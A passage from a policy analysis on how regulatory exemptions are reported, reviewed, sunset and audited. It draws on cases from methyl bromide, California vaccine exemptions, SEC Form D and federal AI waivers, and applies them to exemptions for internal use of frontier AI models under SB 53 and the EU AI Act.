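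A more serious rival explanation is that methyl bromide has fewer substitutes in quarantine. Some official requirements specify no other treatment, and an exporter can't change those requirements alone. The specialists estimate that existing alternatives could replace 30 to 40 percent of quarantine use, or 3,000 to 4,000 tonnes a year. If every user with an alternative had switched, quarantine use would still be 6,000 to 7,000 tonnes a year. On these figures, the shortage of substitutes explains most of the difference between the two exemptions, and the lack of review explains at most the rest.

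That may give review too little credit, because substitutes don't appear by themselves. In 2005 governments argued that critical uses, like quarantine, had no feasible alternative, yet within twelve years users had given up nearly all of those critical uses. Countries that wanted the critical-use exemption had to submit a strategy for phasing out the gas and show that they were working on replacements, while nobody had to do this for quarantine.

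The comparison also offers some evidence against the idea that exemptions tend to grow. As critical uses became harder to get approved, farmers had a reason to describe their fumigation as quarantine use, which had no cap. If they had done so on a large scale, quarantine use would have risen by thousands of tonnes, but it stayed level. The data aren't perfect, since the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel worries that some countries don't know they must report every use, and the treaty's members said in *Decision XXIV/15* that better figures were needed.

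Governments reported both exemptions, so comparing them can't show what would have happened without reports. The comparison is evidence only about what review adds to reporting.

### Medical exemptions from vaccination in California

California requires vaccinations for children starting school. Until 2016, parents could refuse because of personal belief, or a doctor could sign a medical exemption. The state then ended the belief exemption and kept the medical one. Schools had to report their pupils' vaccination status to the state every year, before and after the change.

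The rates in the table are for children in kindergarten, the first year of school. They come mainly from the California Department of Public Health's *Kindergarten and First Grade Immunization Assessment, 2022-2023* and its *Kindergarten Immunization Assessment, 2024-2025*. The right-hand column covers children who lacked a normally required vaccine but were in independent study, a home-based private school or special education, where the law doesn't require vaccination.

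| School year | Permanent medical exemption | Other exempt settings |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 0.2% | Not available |
| 2016–17 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2017–18 | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| 2018–19 | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| 2019–20 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 2020–21 | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| 2021–22 | 0.3% | 2.1% |
| 2022–23 | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| 2023–24 | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| 2024–25 | 0.1% | 3.1% |

Medical exemptions in California rose fivefold in four years while the state was counting them. *The 2016 California policy to eliminate nonmedical vaccine exemptions* (Nyathi, Karpel and colleagues, 2019) estimated how much of the rise was due to the law ending non-medical exemptions, by comparing California with a weighted mix of other states that had similar rates before the law. The law cut non-medical exemptions by an estimated 2.4 percentage points and raised medical ones by 0.4, which offset about a sixth of the reduction. In a comparison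 of counties, non-medical exemptions fell by 3.9 points and medical ones rose by 2.4, offsetting a much larger share. Vaccination coverage rose in both comparisons, so the law worked despite the switch to medical exemptions. The study had only two years of data from after the change.

*Medical exemptions to mandatory vaccinations*, an article on Australian policy, cites research by Mohanty and colleagues, who found that medical exemptions rose most in the Californian counties where belief exemptions had been most common. This suggests that belief exemptions were relabelled as medical ones, since children in those counties had not suddenly become sicker.

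Since 2021, Californian doctors have had to issue new medical exemptions through a statewide database, on a form that officials can review, and the reasons must match national medical guidance. The exemption rate then fell to 0.1 percent, but it is unclear how much of the decline was due to the form. The rate had already dropped from 1.0 to 0.6 percent among children who started school in autumn 2020, before the form was compulsory. Doctors may have become more cautious after legislators passed the new rules in 2019, and the pandemic disrupted schools and their record-keeping. The state also introduced the form and the stricter criteria together, so their effects are hard to separate.

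Some families may also have moved to a different exemption. The share of children with a medical exemption or in the other exempt settings rose from 2.6 percent in 2019–20 to 3.2 percent in 2024–25. The group in other settings was growing before the form existed, though, and independent study expanded during the pandemic for reasons unrelated to vaccines. *Evaluation of Trends in Homeschooling Rates After Elimination of Nonmedical Exemptions* found no increase in homeschooling after the 2016 law, but its data end in 2020, so it can't rule out a later move to homeschooling.

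New York ended its non-medical exemptions in 2019. *School Vaccine Coverage and Medical Exemption Uptake After the New York State Repeal* (Correira, Kamstra and colleagues, 2024) covers 3,632 schools outside New York City, where medical exemptions stayed at about 0.2 percent of pupils and, by one estimate, fell slightly. The researchers suggest that the rules explain the difference from California. Soon after the repeal, New York defined medical exemptions more clearly and required thorough paperwork for each one, while California's law had widened the acceptable reasons to include, for example, a family's medical history.

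Reporting makes it possible to correct an exemption but doesn't ensure that anyone will. Schools in both California and New York reported their exemptions, so reporting can't explain why New York's rate stayed low. In California, the yearly counts let researchers document the rise within about two years, and legislators tightened the rules soon afterwards. Without the counts, critics would have had only anecdotes. But governments have reported quarantine uses of methyl bromide for over twenty years without agreeing on a cap.

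### A notice that companies can skip

A company that sells shares in the United States must either register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which is slow and expensive, or use an exemption. Under the most popular one, Regulation D, a company can raise unlimited money from wealthy investors. It must send the SEC a short notice called Form D within 15 days of the first sale, naming its directors and officers and stating how much it has raised. Filing is free. But it isn't a condition of the exemption, so a company that never files can still use Regulation D.

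In *Strategic Regulatory Non-Disclosure*, Hanley and Yu looked for the forms that should have accompanied about 44,000 venture capital rounds between 2009 and 2019. They found no form for about 58 percent of the rounds.

Some of these companies may not have broken the rule, because they may have used a different exemption that doesn't require the form. Most of the alternatives require a notice to a state regulator, so Hanley and Yu checked California's records for Californian companies with at least one Californian investor. The state notice was also missing in over 54 percent of the rounds that had no federal form. This suggests that many companies filed nothing at all, though Hanley and Yu stress that they can't tell which exemption those companies were using.

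The companies that did not file tended to have more to hide or a better chance of hiding it. Those raising small sums from a few investors in one place were less likely to file, as were young companies and companies in biotech and high technology. Filing also became less common after the SEC moved the form online, where anyone could read it. Companies had reason to dislike the publicity, because patent trolls, which buy patents in order to sue, were more likely to target a company after it filed. When states passed laws against such lawsuits, companies there became more likely to file.

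Avoiding publicity can't be the only reason, because these funding rounds appear in commercial databases that investors and rivals can buy. Hanley and Yu think some companies mainly wanted to avoid the SEC's attention.

Companies that didn't file Form D had little to fear. Hanley and Yu cite a count of 210 SEC cases over unregistered offerings in 2014 and 2015, nearly all of which also involved more serious offences. Their own sample contains about 5,000 companies that didn't file in those years. Croft explains in *The Case of the Missing Form D* that the missing forms make it harder for the SEC to notice when a company breaks the exemption's other conditions, such as the limits on selling to ordinary investors.

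In December 2024 the SEC did penalise several organisations just for failing to file Form D. Together they had left nearly $300 million of offerings unreported and paid $430,000 in penalties, according to the National Law Review. That is about $1.40 for every $1,000 raised. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *SEC Enforcement Actions for Failure to File Form D* (2025) called the cases a wake-up call for start-ups, but a company that expects to pay so little, and probably nothing, may still not file.

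In its statement *Exemptions From Securities Laws Put Investors and the Economy at Risk*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank that favours stricter regulation, recommends making the data a prerequisite for using any such exemption.

### Waivers from the US government's own AI safeguards

The US government has a reporting rule for exemptions from AI safeguards, but it binds only federal agencies. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House budget office, requires agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI by April 2026 or stop using it. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and a way for people to appeal.

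An agency's chief AI officer may waive a safeguard for a particular system, but only after a written assessment finds that the safeguard would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer can't delegate the decision. The agency must then:

- keep a central log of its waivers
- report each one to the budget office within 30 days, with its scope, justification and evidence
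- confirm every year that the waiver is still valid
- publish a summary of it, or state publicly that the agency has none.

This is much more than most exempt companies have to do. Agencies can also avoid the safeguards with less paperwork by concluding that a system isn't high-impact. For uses that the memo presumes to be high-impact, such as assessing a criminal suspect's risk, an official must put that conclusion in writing to the chief AI officer, and the agency should publish a summary. But the budget office sees the document only if it asks, and nobody has to reconfirm the conclusion each year. Small pilot programmes are also exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, and intelligence agencies don't have to apply the safeguards.

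After the deadline passed, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found almost no waivers. The Department of Energy had one, for a document-search tool at Los Alamos that it didn't even class as high-impact. The department had also changed two systems at another laboratory from high-impact to not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency had reclassified a records system in the same way.

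These numbers are tiny, and the reclassifications may be right. Two of the systems were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, an office assistant that may never be the main basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But the pattern is what one would expect when a waiver requires a report and a yearly check, while reclassifying a system mostly requires a memo. FedScoop had earlier reported that agencies differed in how thoroughly they assessed which systems were high-impact. A low number of waivers therefore doesn't mean that agencies apply the safeguards almost everywhere.

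Publication allowed outsiders to check some claims. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact system had the proper safeguards, but its published inventory showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required information for 90 high-impact systems, and it withdrew four others from use or returned them to an earlier stage. Five large departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update and didn't respond, even though the budget office's reporting rule applies to them too.

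### A one-page notice for exempt AI work

A notice for exempt AI work could be much shorter than the reports that developers would otherwise owe. It needs enough information for an official to see that a company is using an exemption and, later, whether that use has grown. The entries below are for the hypothetical company whose 300 engineers are trying out an unreleased model.

| Question | Example entry |
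|---|---|
| Who claims the exemption? | The company's legal name, and the executive who answers for the claim |
| Which exemption, and on what ground? | Internal use: staff are testing whether the model can do routine programming |
| At what scale? | 300 staff, plus about 2,000 hours a day of the model working unsupervised; it can change company code but can't reach outside networks |
| Until when? | 30 June 2027, or the day the company releases the model |

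The question about scale matters most for measuring growth, which a list of systems like the EU's register may not show. On the form above, the number of staff would show growth in use, and the hours of unsupervised work would roughly show growth in weight. If the number of staff stayed at 300 while the hours rose from 2,000 to 50,000, a list of users would not show the change.

Stating the ground for each exemption would make relabelling easier to spot. If a company described its work as a product trial in March and as pure research in April, just after a new duty on product trials began, an official could ask what had changed. The end date would prevent old claims from piling up. A company that still needed the exemption would send a new notice with current figures.

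Companies should also report when they stop using an exemption. Under the Montreal Protocol, only countries applying for critical-use exemptions have to report their stocks of methyl bromide. The specialists say they don't know what happened to the stocks of countries that stopped applying, and they think unreported stocks worldwide may come to about 1,000 tonnes, more than 250 times the amount approved for critical uses in 2024. An AI company that stopped filing might have shut the model down or moved it to a subsidiary, and a closing notice would show which.

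To avoid constant updates, the company could file again only when the scale doubled. A use that grew by 10 percent a month would double about every seven months, so the company would send an extra notice once or twice a year. California's summaries of internal risk would still be useful because they contain the developer's findings, which the notice would leave out. The notice would also cover developers too small to be required to file a summary.

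### Confidential or public

A public notice reaches people who know things that officials don't. A former engineer might recognise that a "trial" was really the company's main production system, and journalists can compare an entry with what a company has told them, as they did with NASA.

Publicity also gives companies a reason to file something vague or not file at all. The American Bar Association warned the SEC in 2007 that some venture funds already refused to let companies file Form D without their consent, and that putting the form online would make such refusals more common. Filing later fell. If an AI developer publicly reported that 300 engineers were using an unreleased model, rivals could infer how close a launch might be.

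Officials could keep the notices confidential and publish totals, such as the number of claims under each exemption and the combined hours of unsupervised work. Outsiders could then follow growth without learning any one company's plans. With only a few developers, though, totals can reveal individual figures. If four companies filed notices and three of them shared their figures, those three could work out the fourth's by subtraction. Publishing broad ranges, or waiting six months to publish, would reduce this risk.

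Confidentiality would not persuade every company to file, since some of those that skipped Form D seem to have been avoiding the SEC itself.

### A formality or a condition

A company that doesn't send a required notice keeps its exemption and risks a small fine if the notice is only a formality. But if the notice is a condition of the exemption, the company isn't exempt and has been breaking all the ordinary duties.

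Making the notice a condition of the exemption can greatly increase a company's incentive to file it. Suppose a company that doesn't file has a 5 percent chance of getting caught. If the fine for the missing form is $10,000, not filing costs the company $500 on average. If the notice is a condition and the penalty for ignoring the main duties is $5 million, not filing costs $250,000 on average. A company that plainly qualifies would then have to value its secrecy very highly to skip a one-page form.

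California makes filing a form a condition of any new medical exemption from vaccination, and the form must go through the state's database. Schools help enforce the rules by checking each child's records before admission. Nobody makes a similar check when a company gives its own staff a new model, so making notice a condition there would increase the penalty for getting caught but not the chance of it. Hanley and Yu could identify missing forms only because a commercial database listed the same funding rounds, and no such database exists for internal uses of AI.

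A strict condition could also punish clerical mistakes too harshly. If a small laboratory files its notice a week late because its only administrator is ill, it would be unreasonable to treat it as having evaded every safety duty in the law. Lawmakers could let a company keep the exemption if it pays a modest fee and files either within, say, 30 days of the deadline or promptly after discovering an honest mistake. A company that did not file until investigators arrived would lose the exemption.

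The federal waiver rule suggests that if only one exemption requires notice, companies may move to a neighbouring one that doesn't. For example, a developer that had to give notice of internal use might call the same work research. The rules should therefore require the same short notice for every exemption that could plausibly apply to the work, including when a developer concludes that its model falls just below a threshold.

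### Cost, leaks, unread reports and false assurance

The cost to companies would probably be small. If a notice took an engineer and a lawyer a day each, at $200 an hour, it would cost $3,200, or 0.03 percent of revenue for a company earning $10 million a year. The cost to the government depends on what officials do with the notices. Estimates for the FDA's proposed rule on food ingredients imply that the agency would spend about $19,000 on each full notice and about $3,400 on each short submission. If 30 developers each sent ten AI notices a year, handling them would cost about $1 million at the lower rate and nearly $6 million at the higher one. AI specialists may be more expensive than food scientists, but the programme would still be small.

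Experience with Form D suggests that money isn't the main obstacle, since companies avoided a form that was free. They seem to have feared the consequences of being noticed, and that fear is partly reasonable, because a leaked notice could help a rival and a frank one could start an investigation. Keeping test results, training methods and security arrangements off the form limits the damage from a leak. Reassuring companies about investigations would be harder, because a regulator that promised never to act on a notice would have no reason to collect it.

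A report may also go unread. The budget office, for example, may never ask to see agencies' conclusions that a system isn't high-impact. Officials could read a few hundred notices about the most powerful models, especially if software flagged the ones where the scale had doubled or the reason for the exemption had changed. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, says that how California triages incoming information is one of the early choices that will shape how it manages AI risk for years.

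False assurance is harder to guard against. A regulator with a list of notices may forget the companies that aren't on it. Anyone who judged the use of Regulation D by the forms filed would have missed more than half of the venture capital rounds in Hanley and Yu's sample. They would also have overestimated how much the typical company had raised, since companies that filed at least once had raised $43 million on average, compared with $29 million for those that never filed. And when filing fell after the form moved online, they might have concluded that companies were using the exemption less.

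Officials can protect themselves by publishing an estimate of missing notices alongside the count of those received, and by checking some of the notices in person. *Trust but Verify* takes a similar view of California's law, which relies on companies to disclose and on government bodies to verify what they disclose. If officials picked 30 of 300 notices at random and found that six understated the scale by half or more, they would estimate that about a fifth of all the notices were unreliable, though with so few checks the true share could plausibly be from 8 to 39 percent.

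## Sunset clauses, review clauses and temporary delays

Officials who learn from notices that an exemption has grown may still lack the votes to narrow it. A sunset clause ends a rule or exemption on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, so the side that wants to keep it needs the votes.

Suppose a legislature has 100 members and needs 51 votes to pass anything. Forty members want to keep an exemption for internal use of AI models, 40 want to end it, and 20 don't care enough to vote either way. Both sides are 11 votes short, so the exemption stays if it is permanent and ends if it has a sunset clause.

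A review clause requires officials to reconsider an exemption, but the exemption continues if they do nothing. In the example, officials would write a report, and the exemption would stay unless the report persuaded at least 11 of the 20 indifferent members. A review clause is weaker than a sunset clause but safer, since a useful exemption can't disappear just because legislators ran out of time.

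### Do temporary laws end?

American colonial legislatures and the early Congresses relied heavily on temporary laws, according to Gersen (2007). Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, found that most of the temporary laws he studied in Israel's parliament had expired, contrary to the common scholarly assumption that lawmakers nearly always renew them. Temporary laws still grew from 3.5 percent of all new laws in the first parliament to 15.4 percent in the nineteenth. The expiries show that sunsets can work, though some temporary laws deal with passing problems and may have had no defenders left when they ended.

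Temporary tax breaks in the United States have defenders, and Congress usually renews them. In December 2015 it extended all 52 temporary tax provisions that had expired at the end of 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Provisions that Expired in 2016 (“Tax Extenders”)*. It made some permanent, including a credit for research spending that it had renewed 16 times since 1981, according to the Tax Policy Center's *What are tax extenders*. The Heritage Foundation's *Failure to Govern* counts 14 renewals of a credit for hiring disadvantaged workers that began in 1996.

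Sherlock (2022) explains in *Expired and Expiring Temporary Tax Provisions (Including “Tax Extenders”)* that Congress tends to renew these provisions in one package, often without systematic review. This defeats much of the purpose of a sunset clause, because a legislator who objected to one of the 52 provisions might have had to vote against the other 51 as well.

The tax record probably makes sunsets look weaker than they are, because Congress set many of the dates for budgetary reasons. Official forecasts assume that a temporary tax cut will expire, so a two-year cut looks much cheaper than a permanent one, even if everyone expects Congress to renew it.

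Congress has let some tax breaks expire, such as its incentives for ethanol fuel, which dated back to 1978 and ended after 2011. GAO had found that the ethanol tax credits duplicated a separate requirement to use renewable fuel and did not increase consumption. That finding probably helped end them, but Congress doesn't always act on such evidence. When it created a tax credit for investment in poor areas in 2000, it required GAO to audit the programme. Heritage, a conservative think tank, complains that Congress renewed that credit in 2019 despite poor results.

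### Renewal without information

Legislators may renew a measure simply because it already exists. Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues (2020), in *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures*, asked about 1,200 Israelis whether to let interrogators use physical force on terrorism suspects. When the policy was new, 59 percent approved it. When it was already in place and about to expire, 75 percent approved an extension, though they hadn't been told whether it worked. It made no significant difference whether the policy had existed for six months or five years.

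The respondents were members of the public answering a survey about a single policy, and some may have reasonably guessed that a policy still in force had been useful. But the result fits Kysar's (2011) argument that sunset clauses in American legislation tend not to give lawmakers better information.

A sunset clause may also help a measure pass. When Motsenok and colleagues offered 395 people a choice, 44 percent approved the policy temporarily, 18 percent approved it permanently and 39 percent rejected it. In their other two experiments, about one in ten people who had rejected the policy accepted it for a shorter period. An exemption could therefore be enacted as a temporary compromise and stay in place because people prefer what they already have. It may also widen. *Unintended Legislative Inertia* (Eyal-Cohen, 2021) traces a large American subsidy that began as a local fix for a temporary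 problem, then grew in scope and size until it was very hard to repeal.

### The surveillance power that lapsed

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, made it easier for US investigators to obtain business records in intelligence cases. Although the section granted a power rather than an exemption, its sunset clause worked the same way. The section was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Liu (2021), in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*, lists eight extensions, some for only a few months.

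Congress passed the first six renewals before the summer of 2013, when the press revealed that the National Security Agency was using the section to collect telephone records in bulk. The controversy made the next renewal much harder. The section lapsed on 1 June 2015, and Congress revived it a day later with new limits. The expiry date gave critics leverage because the government needed their votes to renew the section, but for most of a decade the public had not known about the bulk collection.

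In March 2020 the section lapsed again. The intelligence agencies wanted it made permanent, while privacy advocates in both parties wanted more reform, according to *FISA Authorities Sunset With No Clear Path For Reauthorization* (2020). The House passed a compromise just before the deadline, but it did not become law in time. A year later Congress had still not renewed the section, and the rules on business records had gone back to their October 2001 wording.

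Even after the sunset, investigators could still use the power in investigations that had begun before it, or for offences that might have taken place before it. EFF, a digital-rights group, warned that relying broadly on this exception would defeat the purpose of the sunset.

### Exemptions that outlive their end date

The EU restricts hazardous substances such as lead in electronics but grants time-limited exemptions where manufacturers still need them. A manufacturer that wants a renewal must apply at least 18 months before the exemption ends. The exemption then stays valid until the European Commission decides.

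Suppose an exemption is due to end in June 2027, a manufacturer applies to renew it in December 2025, and the Commission takes four years to answer. The exemption lasts until December 2029, two and a half years past its end date, although nobody decided that it should. While the application is pending, the sunset clause works like a review clause, because the exemption continues until the Commission decides. This rule protects manufacturers from a backlog they didn't cause, but it also lets applicants benefit from a slow decision.

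### What sunsets cost

The alternative is to let exemptions lapse while lawmakers argue, which causes its own problems. In February 2018 Congress renewed a group of expired tax breaks, but only for 2017. Businesses had made their 2017 decisions without knowing whether the breaks would apply, so some received money for things they would have done anyway. Businesses still didn't know what would apply in 2018.

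Repeated renewals also keep lobbyists in work. The Tax Policy Center's *The Perpetual, Immortal, Eternal, Never-Ending Tax Extenders* describes the long record of renewals as a source of client fees. In contrast, the tax scholar George Yin argues in an article from the University of Virginia that companies should pay less to get a temporary law than a permanent one, because it is worth less. Both could be true of one tax break, because lobbying for each renewal might cost less than lobbying for a permanent law, while lobbying for 16 renewals costs more in total. A small AI laboratory would find it especially hard to pay for a campaign every two years.

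### Europe's postponed deadlines

A delay before a duty begins is a temporary exemption for everyone the duty will cover. It ends on the set date unless lawmakers extend it, so companies that want more time have to win a vote.

The AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law that came into force six days earlier delayed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the duties for AI in regulated products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, as Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* shows. The European Parliament approved the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

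The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards, which tell companies how to comply, and to delays in setting up the national authorities that would supervise them. These are good reasons, because a company that has to guess what a duty requires may spend a lot and still fail to comply. But companies that had prepared for August 2026 got no reward for it, and some may now bet on another delay.

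The Commission originally proposed that the duties begin six or 12 months, depending on the type of system, after a decision that standards and other tools were available. Parliament and the Council both rejected this in favour of fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Fixed dates are easier to plan for, and they don't let slow preparation by officials postpone the duties automatically, but legislators could still vote for another delay. Under the law, the Commission should have the supporting material ready in time "to avoid further delays", but there is no provision for what happens if it is late again.

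A temporary exemption can grow longer before anyone has data on its effects, as this one did, since the systems it covers have not yet had to register. One extension, with a plausible reason, doesn't show that the delay will become permanent.

### Systems already on the market

The AI Act also treats older systems and models more gently than new ones. The table follows the amended text that Osborne Clarke published.

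| Already on the market or in use | When it must comply |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 | By 2 August 2027 |
| Tools that generate text, images, audio or video, released before 2 August 2026 | By 2 December 2026, for the duty to mark their output as AI-generated |
| High-risk systems meant for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| AI in certain large EU databases, in use before 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |
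| Other high-risk systems released before their duties begin | Only if their design changes significantly |

All these exemptions have an end date except the one in the last row, which could last indefinitely and cover more units over time. Under the amending law's explanatory notes, a provider that has lawfully sold or put into service at least one unit before the deadline can keep selling units of the same type and model without extra duties, as long as the design stays the same. The company with the tool that sorts job applications could sell one copy on 1 December 2027 and 5,000 more over the next ten years.

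It would be harsh to make companies redesign or withdraw products that were lawful at launch, and the exemption may shrink on its own, since few customers will want software that never improves. But the provider is the first to judge whether a change is significant, and it has a reason to call a large change small. It also has a reason to delay a redesign that would make the tool fairer, because the redesign could trigger all the high-risk duties.

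The cut-off for older systems moved with the start of the duties, so the postponement gave companies 16 more months to launch stand-alone systems that qualify for an exemption with no end date. If they launch 50 such systems a month, 800 more will be exempt.

### Reviews in Brussels and Sacramento

The AI Act's general exemptions have no sunset clause, but the Act has several review clauses. Each year the Commission must assess whether to change the lists of sensitive uses and prohibited practices. By 2 August 2028 it must report on whether the list of sensitive uses needs new areas and whether supervision needs strengthening. It must report on the whole Act a year later, and then repeat both reports every four years. The Commission must propose amendments if it finds them necessary, but Parliament and the Council have to pass them.

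The postponement delayed the duties but not these review dates. The 2028 report could have drawn on two years of experience with stand-alone high-risk systems under the original timetable, but it can now draw on only eight months. For AI in regulated products, the report is due on the day the duties begin.

The Act also lists four matters that must receive specific attention in the 2028 report: the resources of national authorities, the fines they have imposed, technical standards, and how many companies have entered the market. The list doesn't include the use of exemptions, though the Commission may still examine it. By then, the EU register should at least show the number of systems that providers have declared not to be high-risk.

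California will review its definitions much more often. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change which developers SB 53 covers, considering new technology, scientific literature and international standards. The Assembly Appropriations Committee estimated the work could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. An annual review suits a threshold like 10^26 operations, which can become outdated within months.

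An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators replaced that power with recommendations from the department, so changing the threshold now requires a new law. This makes updates slower, but it also protects the law from an official who dislikes it. Company ownership reporting had no such protection when the US Treasury turned against it.

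The review will probably be more useful for the size thresholds than for internal use. It concerns which developers and models the law covers, whereas internal use is left out of the public report because of how the law defines "deploy". The department may also have to conduct the review without the developers' confidential summaries of internal risk.

### An exemption that ends unless the regulator publishes data

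Suppose a state exempts internal use of frontier models from the main duties in its AI safety rules for two years, starting in January 2028. Developers send the regulator a short notice each time they rely on the exemption. If the regulator publishes the total number of notices for each year before the end of 2029, the exemption continues for another two years. Otherwise, it ends and internal models become subject to the same duties as released ones.

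The totals might look like this.

| | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers using the exemption | 12 | 14 |
| Staff with access to exempt models | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Hours of unsupervised work by exempt models, per day | 40,000 | 600,000 |
| Serious incidents reported | 1 | 3 |

The number of developers has risen by 17 percent and staff by 11 percent, but the models' unsupervised work has grown fifteenfold. Legislators would know from these figures that the exemption now covers a very different activity from the one they had in mind. Three incidents are too few to show a trend, but legislators could ask what happened in each.

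Now suppose the exemption has the same two-year sunset but no notices. In late 2029 the legislature holds a hearing. Fourteen developers testify that the exemption is essential and has done no harm. Critics reply that internal use must have grown a great deal, but they can't prove it. Legislators may renew an exemption that is much larger than they realise, or let it lapse and stop useful safety research for no reason. The sunset clause forces them to decide, but their only information about how the exemption is used comes from the companies that benefit from it. Congress was in a slightly better position when it renewed section 215, because it could demand answers from the government's own agencies.

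Developers usually have little reason to help a regulator collect data about them. Tying renewal to published data would also give them a reason to support the regulator's budget, because they would all lose the exemption if the data never appeared. Each might still leave the reporting to the others, so the law would also need to make notice a condition of each company's own exemption.

The regulator could abuse this design. It could end an exemption it disliked by publishing nothing, or preserve one it liked by publishing a single vague number. The law should therefore list the totals it requires and let developers ask a court to order the agency to publish them. A single 90-day extension would cover an honest delay, such as one caused by a government shutdown. An extension that lasted until the agency was ready would repeat the weakness of the electronics rule.

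Developers would need a few months to bring models already in use when the exemption ended into compliance. If those models could stay exempt indefinitely, developers would rush to put models into internal use just before the deadline, as companies can now do with high-risk systems in Europe.

At the pace METR measured from 2019 to 2025, the length of tasks that models can complete grows about elevenfold in two years and more than a hundredfold in four. A review every four years, as in the EU, could come after the exempt activity had changed drastically.

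If the regulator only had to publish its figures, the exemption would continue unless its opponents could pass a law to narrow it, however alarming the figures were. Legislators could deal with this by adding a limit. If unsupervised work had grown more than tenfold, the exemption would end unless they voted to keep it. In the example above, the developers would then need 51 votes to keep the exemption, and everyone voting would have seen the figures.

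## Detecting misuse of an exemption

Published totals are useful only if the claims behind them are true. A developer that reports 300 staff and 2,000 hours of unsupervised work a day may have left out its busiest team, or may never have qualified for the exemption.

A company misuses an exemption when it claims the exemption without meeting its conditions. Suppose a law exempts models that a developer's own staff are testing. A developer misuses the exemption if it runs its customer service on such a model and calls this a test. If the law doesn't limit how long a test can last, a developer may not be misusing the exemption when its staff test a model for two years by having it write most of the company's code. Lawmakers may not have imagined such a test, but the remedy is to amend the law rather than punish the company. Avoision, which falls between legal avoidance and illegal evasion,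 is harder to classify. For example, if a developer hires a client's 2,000 employees on one-dollar contracts, nobody can be sure whether they count as its staff until a court decides.

An agency that finds no misuse hasn't shown that an exemption is small or harmless. In the earlier example of the two-year exemption, unsupervised work grew fifteenfold, and every claim to the exemption could have been valid.

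Some wrongful claims are honest mistakes. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

### Comparing a claim with independent records

The easiest way to find wrongful claims is to compare claims with records that someone else keeps. Pätzold and Winner checked Austrian commuting claims against postcodes, and Hanley and Yu checked the SEC's forms against a commercial database. The method works best when the record keeper gains nothing from a false entry, and it cannot check anything that no outsider records.

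For AI, the most promising records concern computing. Cloud companies rent out chips and bill for them by the hour. Suppose each chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second. A training run of 10^26 operations, California's threshold, would take about 69 million chip-hours, or 20,000 chips running for nearly five months. At $2 an hour, the bill would be about $140 million. If a company with such a bill had not told the state about any frontier model, an official would have good reason to ask what the chips were for.

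But an official couldn't tell from the cloud bill alone what the computing was used for. The same chips might have served customers or run hundreds of small experiments, and neither would bring the company under the law. A developer with its own data centres has no cloud bill, and its purchases of chips and electricity would show how much computing it could do but not how it used that capacity. Some of the largest cloud companies also build frontier models or invest in companies that do, so they are less independent than the Danish employers and banks whose reports kept taxpayers honest. SB 53 also doesn't require cloud companies to report anything.

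Cloud records would be weaker evidence about internal use than about training runs, because a training run is one enormous job, while staff use is mixed in with everything else a company does. The developer's own logs could separate staff use from the rest. They could show, for example, 50,000 hours of unsupervised work a day at a company whose notice reported 2,000. But someone would have to go into the company to read the logs.

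### Looking for clusters below a limit

Bunching can show that firms are responding to a limit, even when every individual claim looks normal. Suppose the general pattern of firm sizes suggests that 20 firms in a region should have 49 employees, but 60 report that number. About 40 of them report it because of the limit. The data can't show which 40, or whether they stopped hiring or merely under-reported their staff, as some French firms may have done.

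There are too few frontier models for this to work, even if outsiders could measure training compute exactly. If we expected one model just below a compute threshold, we would find three or more by chance about 8 percent of the time.

When an exemption depends on purpose, an agency that is notified of exemption claims can look for many claims made around the same time, since there is no numerical threshold for firms to stay just below. For example, if 40 companies relabeled their work as research in the month after a new duty began, the agency could review those claims first.

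### Random audits

An audit can find misuse that no one outside the firm has recorded, and auditing firms at random lets an agency estimate how common misuse is among all firms that claim the exemption. Suppose 200 firms claim an exemption and 20 of them do so wrongly. If the agency audits 20 of the 200 at random, it has about an 89 percent chance of picking at least one wrongful claimant.

The table shows how that chance depends on the number of claimants and wrongful claims, assuming that an audit always recognises a wrongful claim.

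| Firms claiming the exemption | Wrongful claims | Audits | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 20 | 89% |
| 200 | 4 | 20 | 35% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 40% |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 100% |

Real audits miss some wrongful claims. If an audit recognised only half, the 89 percent in the first row would fall to about 65 percent, and the 20 percent in the third row would fall to 10 percent.

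Finding one wrongful claim is also of limited use in estimating how common they are. An agency that found two in its 20 audits would estimate that 10 percent of all claims were wrong, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 30 percent. The audits would deter few firms unless the penalties were large. In the earlier model of 100 firms, 83 would still relabel if they faced a $5 million penalty and a 10 percent chance of discovery.

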